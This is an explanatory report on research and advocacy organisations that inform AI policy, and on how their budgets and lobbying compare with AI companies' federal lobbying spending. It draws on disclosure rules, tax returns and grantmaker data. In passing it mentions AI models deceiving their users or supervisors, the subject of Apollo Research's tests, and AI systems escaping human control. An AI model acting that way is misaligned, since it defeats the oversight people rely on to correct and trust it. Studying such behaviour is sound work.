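# Research organisations that inform AI policy, and their budgets compared with industry lobbying

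## Which research organisations inform AI policy, and what do they do?

Research organisations that inform AI policy are think tanks, university centres and technical non-profits whose main work is analysing or testing artificial intelligence, partly for lawmakers. Their staff publish reports, testify before legislatures, comment on draft rules, brief officials and occasionally take temporary government jobs. Advocacy groups may also publish research, but their main work is persuading officials or the public to adopt a policy. Both kinds of organisation often deal with the same bills as frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models and employ their own lobbyists.

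### Think tanks and university centres

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, does most of what a policy think tank does. According to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its researchers testified in 2025 to a House subcommittee about trade secrets in AI and to a Senate committee about Chinese technology transfer. They also briefed congressional staff, answered a Trump administration request for information on high-skilled immigration, and maintained free data tools such as an explorer of the semiconductor supply chain. For one study, they reviewed nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards to see how commercial firms and the military work together on AI. The chairman of the House committee on China later gave the keynote at a CSET conference on the subject. CSET also says the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports,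 but a report for its own supporters is weak evidence of influence.

GovAI, a London research centre that began ten years ago, takes a more direct part in drafting policy. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that Markus Anderljung, one of its researchers, served as a vice-chair in drawing up the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. GovAI also seconded staff to the British government's technology department and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates policy. About 60% of alumni of its three-month fellowships hold a lasting job in AI governance a year afterwards, some in the US Senate or the UK's AI Security Institute and others at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI advises companies as well as governments, mainly on their safety frameworks, the internal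 policies that set out what a developer will do when a model becomes dangerous.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) contributed to the same European code. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on legal questions and testified before the European Parliament. Roles like Winter's and Anderljung's cost an organisation little more than a salary, and they let a researcher take part while the text can still be changed.

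Think tanks study widely different subjects. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in Washington, works largely on national security questions such as export controls on chips. The AI Now Institute, in New York, studies the power of large technology companies and how their systems affect workers and the public.

### Technical groups

Some organisations reach officials mainly through their tests of AI systems. METR, in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own, based on how long a skilled person would need. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that a model will deceive the people who use or supervise it. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, builds tests and supports other safety researchers. Outside the field, it is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023, signed by executives of several leading AI companies, that ranked the risk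 of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

These groups can inform a bill without arguing for it. A legislator who wants to require safety testing needs to know what the tests can detect, and few people outside the companies can explain this. The distinction between technical groups and think tanks is also loose. For example, GovAI's researchers proposed a standard for how developers should report tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, which is technical work with an obvious use in regulation.

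### Advocacy groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies Congress for safeguards on AI. Encode began as a youth organisation and promotes state and federal bills. ControlAI started in Britain and asks legislators there and abroad to support limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Groups like these propose bill language, look for a legislator to introduce it, and try to gather votes. Some use their own employees for this work, and others hire professional lobbyists. U.S. Senate lobbying records list Allegiance Strategies, a Virginia firm, as working for the American Security Fund, a non-profit that advocates for AI safety and biosecurity.

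These research and advocacy organisations also differ in which harms they focus on. One camp, which includes the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, worries about catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure, or AI systems that escape human control. Its members tend to want tests before release, reports of serious incidents and controls on advanced chips. The other camp works on harms that people already suffer, such as biased hiring software, surveillance, unsafe products and lost bargaining power at work. It includes AI Now, along with civil liberties groups, consumer organisations and trade unions that were active long before modern AI. The two camps compete for legislators' attention and have sometimes distrusted each other, but their work overlaps. Both want companies to disclose more, and GovAI, for example, studies both bioterrorism and the labour market.

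### Charities, action funds and super PACs

In the United States, a group's legal form determines how much it may lobby. Most think tanks and universities are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They can offer donors a tax deduction, and in return they accept limits on their political activity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a report to Congress, explains that lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's activities and that a charity may not take any part in a campaign for or against a candidate. How much lobbying counts as substantial depends on which of two legal tests applies to the charity.

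A 501(c)(4) organisation, known in the tax code as a social welfare organisation, has no such ceiling. The IRS, the federal tax authority, lets it make lobbying its primary activity as long as the legislation relates to its purpose. It may also spend on elections if this stays secondary. The drawback is that donors generally cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*.

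A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited money from individuals, companies and unions and spend it on elections, usually on advertising, independently of the candidates, according to the Federal Election Commission's guide *Types of nonconnected PACs*. It may not give money directly to a candidate or party and must report its donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. If a 501(c)(4) is one of those donors, the public sees the organisation's name but usually not the names of the people who funded it.

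Chung says the choice between charity and 501(c)(4) status depends on whether a group values deductible gifts or political activity more. Many groups avoid choosing and run one of each. The Center for AI Safety is a charity that does research, while its sister 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, works on policy. The Action Fund's priorities include American chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware and the prevention of malicious use. On its website, it describes this work as convening, collaborating and educating policymakers, all of which a charity could also do. But it has also been on the federal lobbying register since September 2023, and because it is a separate 501(c)(4), it can lobby as much as it can afford to without endangering the charity.

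A charity's grant to an organisation that lobbies may itself count as lobbying, so the Center for AI Safety cannot simply pass on its tax-deductible donations to an action fund. An action fund needs donors willing to give without a tax deduction. Charities also have a reason to set one up early, because a charity that loses its status through too much lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4).

### What a lobbying disclosure contains

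Most comparisons between research organisations and industry lobbying rely on the reports that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation with lobbyists on its own staff must register once it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter to lobby. Someone counts as a lobbyist if they are paid, contact covered officials more than once for a client, and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A think-tank analyst who spends those months writing, apart from brief meetings with two Senate aides, therefore doesn't count as a lobbyist.

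Once registered, the organisation files a quarterly report listing its lobbyists, the general issues and specific bills they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and a good-faith estimate of its lobbying spending, to the nearest $10,000. It reports political contributions on a separate form twice a year.

One example is the *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey H. Starr signed on 15 July for the second quarter. It covers lobbying in both houses of Congress on issues including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Under trade and science alone, it lists sixteen bills, on subjects including chip smuggling, protection for AI whistleblowers and, in one case, the effect of AI on jobs. Under a budget heading, it also lists federal funding for research on controlling AI. It names seven lobbyists and their former government posts. Two are former members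 of Congress, and the rest worked for members of both parties. The form has no space for which officials they met, which side they took on each bill, or how the money was divided among the sixteen bills.

The information that lobbyists report is fairly reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, checks a random sample of reports every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), it examined 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of such reports. About 22% of reports may have left out a lobbyist's earlier government post. GAO draws its sample from the reports on file, however, and the law does not require it to look for organisations that should have registered but never did.

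The larger difficulty is that tax law and disclosure law define lobbying differently. The table compares the two definitions, using Chung's account of the tax rules, the House guidance and the text of the disclosure law in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*.

| Activity | Lobbying under the charity tax rules? | Lobbying in a federal disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a nonpartisan study | Generally no | No, unless staff prepared it for use in a lobbying contact |
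| Testifying at a committee's request | Generally no | No |
| Filing a public comment on a proposed agency rule | No | No |
| Meeting a political appointee about that rule | No | Yes |
| Meeting a congressional aide to urge support for a bill | Yes | Yes |
| Meeting a state legislator about a state bill | Yes | No |
| Buying advertisements that ask the public to contact Congress | Yes | No, as to the cost of placing them |

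Much of what CSET did in 2025 falls in the first three rows, including some work with a plain political point. For example, three of its analysts argued in the newspaper *The Hill* that Congress would damage American innovation and security if it stopped states from regulating AI. This was not a lobbying contact because they made the case in print, but it would have been one if they had made the same case privately to a senator's staff.

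Whether research counts as lobbying depends on the researcher's purpose. In one of the House guidance's examples, an assistant at a defence contractor prepares talking points for the chief executive's meeting with an official, and the contractor must count part of the assistant's pay as a lobbying expense. A think tank that publishes similar material for anyone to read generally has nothing to report. Some charities may use the tax definition of lobbying when they fill in the federal form, so different organisations' totals do not always measure the same activity.

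### The claim that industry outspends them

A think tank that only publishes studies and gives testimony may report no lobbying spending, even if it is well funded and officials often call it. Comparisons based on lobbying reports are therefore almost bound to support the claim, common among people who want stricter AI laws, that companies far outspend think tanks and technical groups.

Comparing a think tank's whole budget with a company's lobbying total, on the other hand, overstates the think tank's relative spending on political influence. Most of a research budget pays for work that involves no contact with legislators, while the company's figure leaves out its own policy research and much of its public advertising. The two sides are also hard to separate. Action funds and super PACs can spend far more on politics than the charities associated with them, some wealthy donors fund advocacy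 for regulation, and AI companies do not all want the same laws. It also remains to be shown that the money determines policy. Anderljung did not need to outspend anyone to help draft the European code, though it is less clear whether such access can withstand a well-funded campaign against a bill.

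## How much does the AI industry spend on lobbying?

Meta spent $26.29 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The companies that mainly build AI models spent far less. OpenAI spent $2.99 million, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Anthropic spent $3.13 million.

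These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, because the filings do not divide the money by issue. In the second quarter of 2025, for example, Amazon lobbied on satellite communications, music licensing, taxes and telehealth as well as AI, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Nobody outside Amazon can tell how much it spent lobbying on AI. Every published total for "AI lobbying" therefore depends on which organisations and reports its compilers chose to include.

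### Counting the lobbyists

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counts AI lobbyists rather than spending. It was written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, and is based on a search of House lobbying reports from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. It found that the number of people lobbying on these subjects rose from 1,332 in 2022, or 11% of all federal lobbyists, to 3,570 in 2025, or 26%.

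One mention of AI in a year was enough to include a lobbyist in the count, so someone who spent 2025 on drug prices and raised AI at a single meeting counts as much as someone who worked for OpenAI all year. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the search also missed some people, because a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" on the form may well have been working on data centres.

Many lobbyists have several clients, so the report also counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Of these, 5,016 (82%) involved companies and their trade associations. The rest involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the accounting-software company Intuit (51) and Amazon (48).

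The 82% covers clients with varied interests, so it doesn't measure the share of lobbyists who oppose regulation. Software and services companies account for less than a third of the corporate pairings. The drug industry's main trade association had 30 AI lobbyists, and Walmart and the American Hospital Association had 28 each. A hospital association may care a great deal about AI in medical billing and hardly at all about safety tests for frontier models. Some universities among the non-corporate clients may just want research money.

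OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political spending, counted 774 organisations with lobbyists working on AI in 2025, about five times as many as in 2020 (*Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, republished by Truthout). In a similar count, Tanglis and O'Grady found more than 1,000, probably because they also searched for data centres and self-driving vehicles. In both counts, the sharp rise began in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

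### Totals in dollars

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government added up the fees in every outside firm's report that contained one of a long list of keywords, from "artificial intelligence" to "smart glasses".

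This method overcounts some spending and misses some. If a client pays a firm $100,000 to lobby on AI and taxes, the whole $100,000 goes into the total. The total also includes spending by some of the AI companies' opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. A society of composers and music publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. The total leaves out the reports that companies file for themselves, so it misses the pay of their in-house lobbyists.

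Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that eleven technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on all federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year before. The companies include Snap, X and the owners of TikTok, which have many reasons to lobby besides AI. The total seems to exclude Amazon. Issue One's second-quarter figures add up to about $21.5 million without Amazon, and its *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives $20 million for the first quarter, which together account for nearly all of the $41.8 million. Amazon spent $4.4 million in the first quarter alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), so including it would probably raise the half-year total by about a fifth.

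The choice of companies matters just as much for 2025. Issue One counted $71 million for eight companies, not including Amazon, Apple or Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a figure about 50% higher. According to Truthout, health, finance, insurance and property organisations that mentioned AI in their reports spent $503 million on lobbying in 2025, but most of that presumably went on lobbying on their usual issues, such as Medicare payments.

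### Spending by company

Totals for individual companies are more reliable, as long as they come from the companies' own reports. The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Amounts marked "about" for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from growth rates and running totals in the published analyses. A dash means that the sources used for the table had no figure, not that the company stopped lobbying.

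| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | about 24.3 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | – | – | 17.89 | 4.4 | – | – |
| Alphabet | – | about 14.9 | 16.62 | 4.13 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | – | about 10.3 | 10.1 | – | about 3 | – |
| Nvidia | about 0.6 | 0.64 | 4.9 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | about 0.3 | about 1.8 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
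| Anthropic | 0.21 (outside firms) | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Andreessen Horowitz (outside firms only) | – | about 0.3 | 1.0 | – | – | – |

Most of the annual totals, and the second-quarter amounts for 2026, come from Issue One's analyses. Amazon's 2025 total is from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Legilist, a database of lobbying records, lists Anthropic's reports for 2024 and 2025. For the start of 2026, the table uses reports filed by Nvidia (2026) and Anthropic (2026), and press accounts of the other companies' filings. Meta's latest figure is from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

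Alphabet's lobbying spending is the hardest to measure among the large companies because it reports through several subsidiaries (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*). For the second quarter of 2026, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One gives $5.3 million for all of Alphabet. The same difference probably explains why *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $13.1 million for Alphabet in 2025 and Issue One gives $16.62 million.

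Bloomberg Government found that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024. This figure is not comparable with the others because it excludes any spending on the firm's own lobbyists.

The AI companies' spending has grown much faster than Meta's. Meta spent about 34 times as much as Anthropic in 2024, but less than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026, even though Meta's own spending was slightly higher than a year earlier. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI all spent record amounts in the third quarter of 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), OpenAI had never spent more than $1 million in a quarter before 2026, whereas Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021.

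OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, so their lobbying reports come closest to showing what is spent on AI lobbying alone. The two companies spent $6.1 million in 2025 and $9.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. The industry's total is higher, because some of the $19 million Meta spent on lobbying over the same nine months went to AI, as did some of what Google, Microsoft and Amazon spent.

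### Conflicting figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported spending a total of $5.79 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, as the Argentine news site Infobae pointed out: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. The technology site The Verge also reached $5.8 million, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, gives a widely repeated figure of about $7.5 million, which is too high.

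Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two companies use the disclosure law's. But this cannot explain the missing $1.7 million, because the three reported amounts add up to the same total regardless of how each company calculated its own.

More likely, POGO also added the reports of outside lobbying firms. A company with its own lobbyists includes outside firms' fees in its total, and each firm reports the same fees as income, so adding the two kinds of report together counts the fees twice. U.S. Senate records show that one outside firm reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the fourth quarter of 2025 and that another received $40,000 in the previous quarter.

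Nvidia's annual totals conflict in the same way. Infobae gives $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, but Nvidia's own reports for those nine months total only $4.69 million. For 2025, ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, gives $3.46 million for the first three quarters, and Quiver Quantitative, a financial data service, lists $1.44 million for the fourth, for a total of $4.9 million. Quiver Quantitative also lists a second version of the fourth-quarter report that is $20,000 higher, and Issue One gives $4.95 million for the year. These differences are minor, but Infobae's 2025 figure is about $1 million higher than the other totals.

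Published totals for Anthropic show the same pattern of double counting. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, while Anthropic reported $1.01 million and $840,000. The newspaper's figure of $210,000 for 2023 is probably sound because Anthropic filed no reports of its own that year that could have been counted twice.

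POGO found that the three companies' combined spending rose 23% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and 61% from a year earlier. The companies' own reports show rises of about 31% and 51%, so POGO does not appear to have exaggerated the trend.

### What the disclosures leave out

Federal reports generally exclude lobbying in the states, although a company that uses the tax code's definition may include some of it. Much of the fight over AI law has taken place in the states, and state records do not reliably supply the missing figures. ICCR cites an analysis of one company's lobbying in 48 states, 25 of which did not disclose how much the company had spent.

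Companies also lobby through trade associations, which file federal lobbying reports under their own names. Nvidia names four that it supports but does not say how much of its payments they use for lobbying, according to ICCR. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios. Its report does not show which member paid for what.

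Some advisers do not register as lobbyists. TurbineOne, a company that makes AI for the military, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on how to present its technology. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the public never sees the fees, Bloomberg Government reports. Tanglis and O'Grady report that a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission runs a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition in rule-making at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states. PJM's decisions help determine how quickly data centres get power and who pays for it, but the firm's work there does not appear in lobbying data.

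The reports also exclude most of the cost of advertising to the public, gifts to think tanks, and the more than $190 million that Issue One says technology companies had put into super PACs by April 2026. Nor can lobbying totals reflect the value of personal access to officials, which may cost a company nothing. For example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, received a seat on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One.

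Company totals therefore overstate large technology firms' spending on federal AI lobbying and understate their total spending on political influence. The filings don't contain enough information to calculate either error.

### What the companies lobby for

Not all of the AI industry's lobbying money goes towards opposing regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". According to the same article, some AI companies favour more oversight. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, said the industry's lobbying had been as much about winning government support as about deterring regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection that would let competitors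 share information, and also lobbied on cybersecurity tests and safety oversight.

Sometimes the companies oppose each other directly. Munis reports that in Illinois in 2026, OpenAI supported a bill that would exempt frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic supported a different bill, which would make developers publish safety and child-protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents that could cause mass casualties. Both companies' spending counts equally toward a national total for AI industry lobbying.

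Anthropic and Nvidia also disagree about selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter controls, and Nvidia, which designs the chips, has campaigned against them. Both companies reported lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act, an export-control bill, in early 2026. The disclosure form does not record which side a company took, so anyone separating the spending into support and opposition has to rely on public statements.

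Anthropic, too, lobbies on more than safety rules. Some of its lobbying in early 2026 concerned its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In the second quarter it lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls. According to Axios, the Commerce Department had by then imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, which took its models offline and forced it to negotiate. Some of the $1.97 million it spent that quarter may therefore have gone towards getting those controls lifted.

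## How much money do the research organisations have, and who provides it?

The American groups that lobby for AI safety rules have small budgets, but some of the grantmakers that fund them have very large ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spent $2.6 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, awarded $409 million in 2025 from the two funds that support its AI work, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A few donors supply most of the field's money, and little of it pays for lobbying.

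### Budgets of individual organisations

The table below gives amounts in millions of dollars. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a charity that makes grants and runs its own programmes on the risks of AI. Its figures come from its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025. METR's come from the tax return summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, and those for the Center for AI Safety come from Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile in a database of charities and funders. The figures for ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund come from their tax returns on Siviq, a website of non-profit tax data.

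| Organisation | Year of accounts | Revenue | Spending | Staff costs | Reported lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 5.0 | about 0.45 in total, to March 2026 |
| METR | 2024 | 13.6 | 8.2 | about 4.1 | – |
| Center for AI Safety | 2024 | 10.2 | 7.2 | – | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2024 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 (8 employees) | up to 2.81, April 2024 to early 2026 |
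| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2024 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 (4 employees) | 0.50 in 2024, outside firms only |
| Encode | – | – | – | – | 0.09 over three reports |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | – | – | – | – | 1.8 in 2025 |
| Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund | – | – | – | – | 0.05 in 2025 |

A dash in the table means that its sources give no figure. They also give no totals for GovAI or AI Now. CSET does not file its own tax return because it is part of Georgetown University. ControlAI's entry in the German Bundestag (2026) lobby register names gifts as its main source of money but gives no total budget. The entry shows no spending on lobbying in Germany in 2025, but ControlAI only registered there in January 2026.

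Revenue can be a poor guide to what a group can spend. More than half of ARI's 2024 revenue was $3.1 million that donors had pledged but ARI had not received by the end of the year, when it had only about $265,000 in cash and savings.

METR took in $5.4 million more than it spent. Contributions made up 99.7% of its revenue. It reported no income from service fees, so AI developers were not paying it as customers to test their models.

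FLI is the largest organisation in the table, but it gave $26.7 million in grants to other charities, which left $19.5 million of its spending for its own programmes and administration. It spent more on marketing and communications ($5.8 million) than on payroll. Most of the grant money is hard to trace because the accounts do not name the recipients and, according to Manifund, FLI's public list for 2025 contains only eight grants, worth $7.08 million in total.

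### Spending on lobbying

ARI has spent $2.81 million on federal lobbying since April 2024, according to the political data service Legis1. That total may count $980,000 twice, because three outside firms earned that amount from ARI and Legis1 may have added their reports to ARI's own. If so, ARI spent about $1.83 million. ARI reported $230,000 in the filing it made in October 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024).

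ARI's tax return shows how the advocacy group divided its money in 2024. It spent $1.36 million, just over half of its budget, on advocacy and lobbying, and $542,000 on policy research. It paid two outside lobbying firms a total of $467,500, and spent $463,000 on its senior vice-president for government affairs, including benefits.

ARI's tax return shows that it paid one of those firms, Navigators Global, $240,000 in 2024, but Legis1 attributes only $140,000 to the firm in total. Some of what ARI counted as lobbying on its tax return may have fallen outside the disclosure law's definition.

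The Center for AI Safety Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237 in 2024, about a fifth of its spending, and spent almost as much on legal fees, according to its return on Siviq. It co-sponsored California's AI safety bill SB 1047 that year, so some of the lobbying fees may have paid for work in Sacramento rather than Washington.

Other groups spend much less. Encode has reported spending $90,000 across three filings, according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. Its report for the second quarter of 2025, in U.S. Senate (2025) records, lists expenses of $50,000 and two lobbyists, who worked on the proposed preemption of state AI laws, the removal of sexual images from online platforms, and a military research programme on the reliability of AI. The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, reported spending $483,720 across nine filings, according to Legis1.

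FLI spends little on lobbying for its size. It has used the law firm Dentons, and its lobbying filings total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to Congress.wiki. It spent almost 13 times as much on marketing and communications in 2025 alone.

These groups also lobby state governments. Encode and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that does not publicly disclose its donors, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*.

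### The grantmakers

Manifund's bulletin tracks thirteen AI safety grantmakers, including Manifund itself, which runs a public funding platform. The table shows the six largest by expected giving in 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Grantmaker | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
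| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | – |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Seven others | about 32 | about 138 | Various |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,852 | |

The totals are approximate because some money appears twice. Coefficient, for example, funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. The list also leaves out several funders, including FLI.

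Of Coefficient's $409 million, $324.3 million comes from a fund for AI work and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks more generally, so not all of it is for AI. The $1 billion allocated for 2026 is also for catastrophic risks, not only AI.

That figure is also a plan, and the grants listed in Coefficient's public database fall well short of it. By autumn 2026, the database listed about $287 million in grants from the two funds for the year. It omits some of the largest awards, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the technical group Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these brings the known total to at least $527 million.

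Several of the other forecasts are weaker. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview has taken down the web page that gave its $200 million target. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and its interests include animal welfare as well as AI.

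The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, this does not seem to have happened, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

### A small number of donors

Coefficient supplied 72% of the money that Manifund counted for 2025. Together with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), it supplied 78%. The two funders depended mainly on Facebook co-founder Moskovitz, his wife Cari Tuna, and early Skype developer Tallinn that year.

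Coefficient's expected share falls to 54% in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation has started making grants. But SFF's growth did not make the field less dependent on its largest donors. In SFF's main round for 2026, Tallinn is funding $34.1 million, about as much as SFF gave in total the year before, and Moskovitz is funding $29 million. Nearly all of the increase comes from Moskovitz, who was already Coefficient's co-founder and main donor along with Tuna.

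Coefficient usually finds organisations to fund through its own research instead of choosing among applications. A policy group that it does not want to fund has few other places to ask for several million dollars.

Astralis is an exception. It says no single donor dominates its funding, and it accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

Individual organisations can be even more dependent on a single donor than the field as a whole. One donor provided 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025. The accounts show grants of $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. At the end of the year, FLI had net assets of $4.3 million, enough to fund about eleven weeks of its own work if it made no grants. Tallinn was an unpaid director of FLI in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

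ARI also has one very large supporter, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which uses Coefficient's former name. Impala lists $16.8 million from the fund but does not give the period. That is almost three times ARI's total revenue for 2023 and 2024, so much of it must belong to later years.

The Center for AI Safety appears less dependent on any one funder, since none provides half or more of its revenue. However, two of the main funders that Impala names are the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Both manage accounts through which individuals give to charity, so the original donors are not identified, and one person could give through both.

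AI companies have also begun to fund advocates of more regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation that advocates for AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That is nearly four times ARI's 2024 revenue. Coefficient normally donates its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend.

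### Technical research and policy work

The grantmakers' totals do not show how much money reaches people who work on legislation. Coefficient said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). Subtracting this from the $409 million leaves $58 million, or 14%, for policy and everything else.

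This is a rough estimate at best. The $351 million is more than the published total of Coefficient's AI fund, so some of it must have come from its other fund or from unpublished grants. Fieldbuilding can include training for policy jobs, which would raise the policy share. But some of the remaining $58 million probably went to risks other than AI.

Tax returns give another estimate of the split between technical and policy work. In 2024, METR and the Center for AI Safety, which mainly do technical work, spent a combined $15.4 million. ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which mainly do policy work, spent $5 million, or 24% of the four groups' total. Counting all of FLI's spending on its own programmes that year as policy work would raise the policy share to about 47%, but this overstates the share because FLI also works on other things.

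Policy work therefore probably receives between about a seventh and a little under half of the money. Lobbying receives much less. ARI and the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $969,000 in 2024, about 5% of what the four groups spent. That figure excludes the cost of lobbyists on their own staff.

Much of the new money is also unsuited to policy work. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme concentrates on biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Nvidia has committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to safety and security research on AI agents in the UK. That helps laboratories run experiments, but think tanks can't use it to pay staff such as lawyers.

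Some funders find policy grants difficult to make. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers said one reason was institutional friction over grants to individuals, to companies and for "policy-adjacent work". Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, still supports AI governance.

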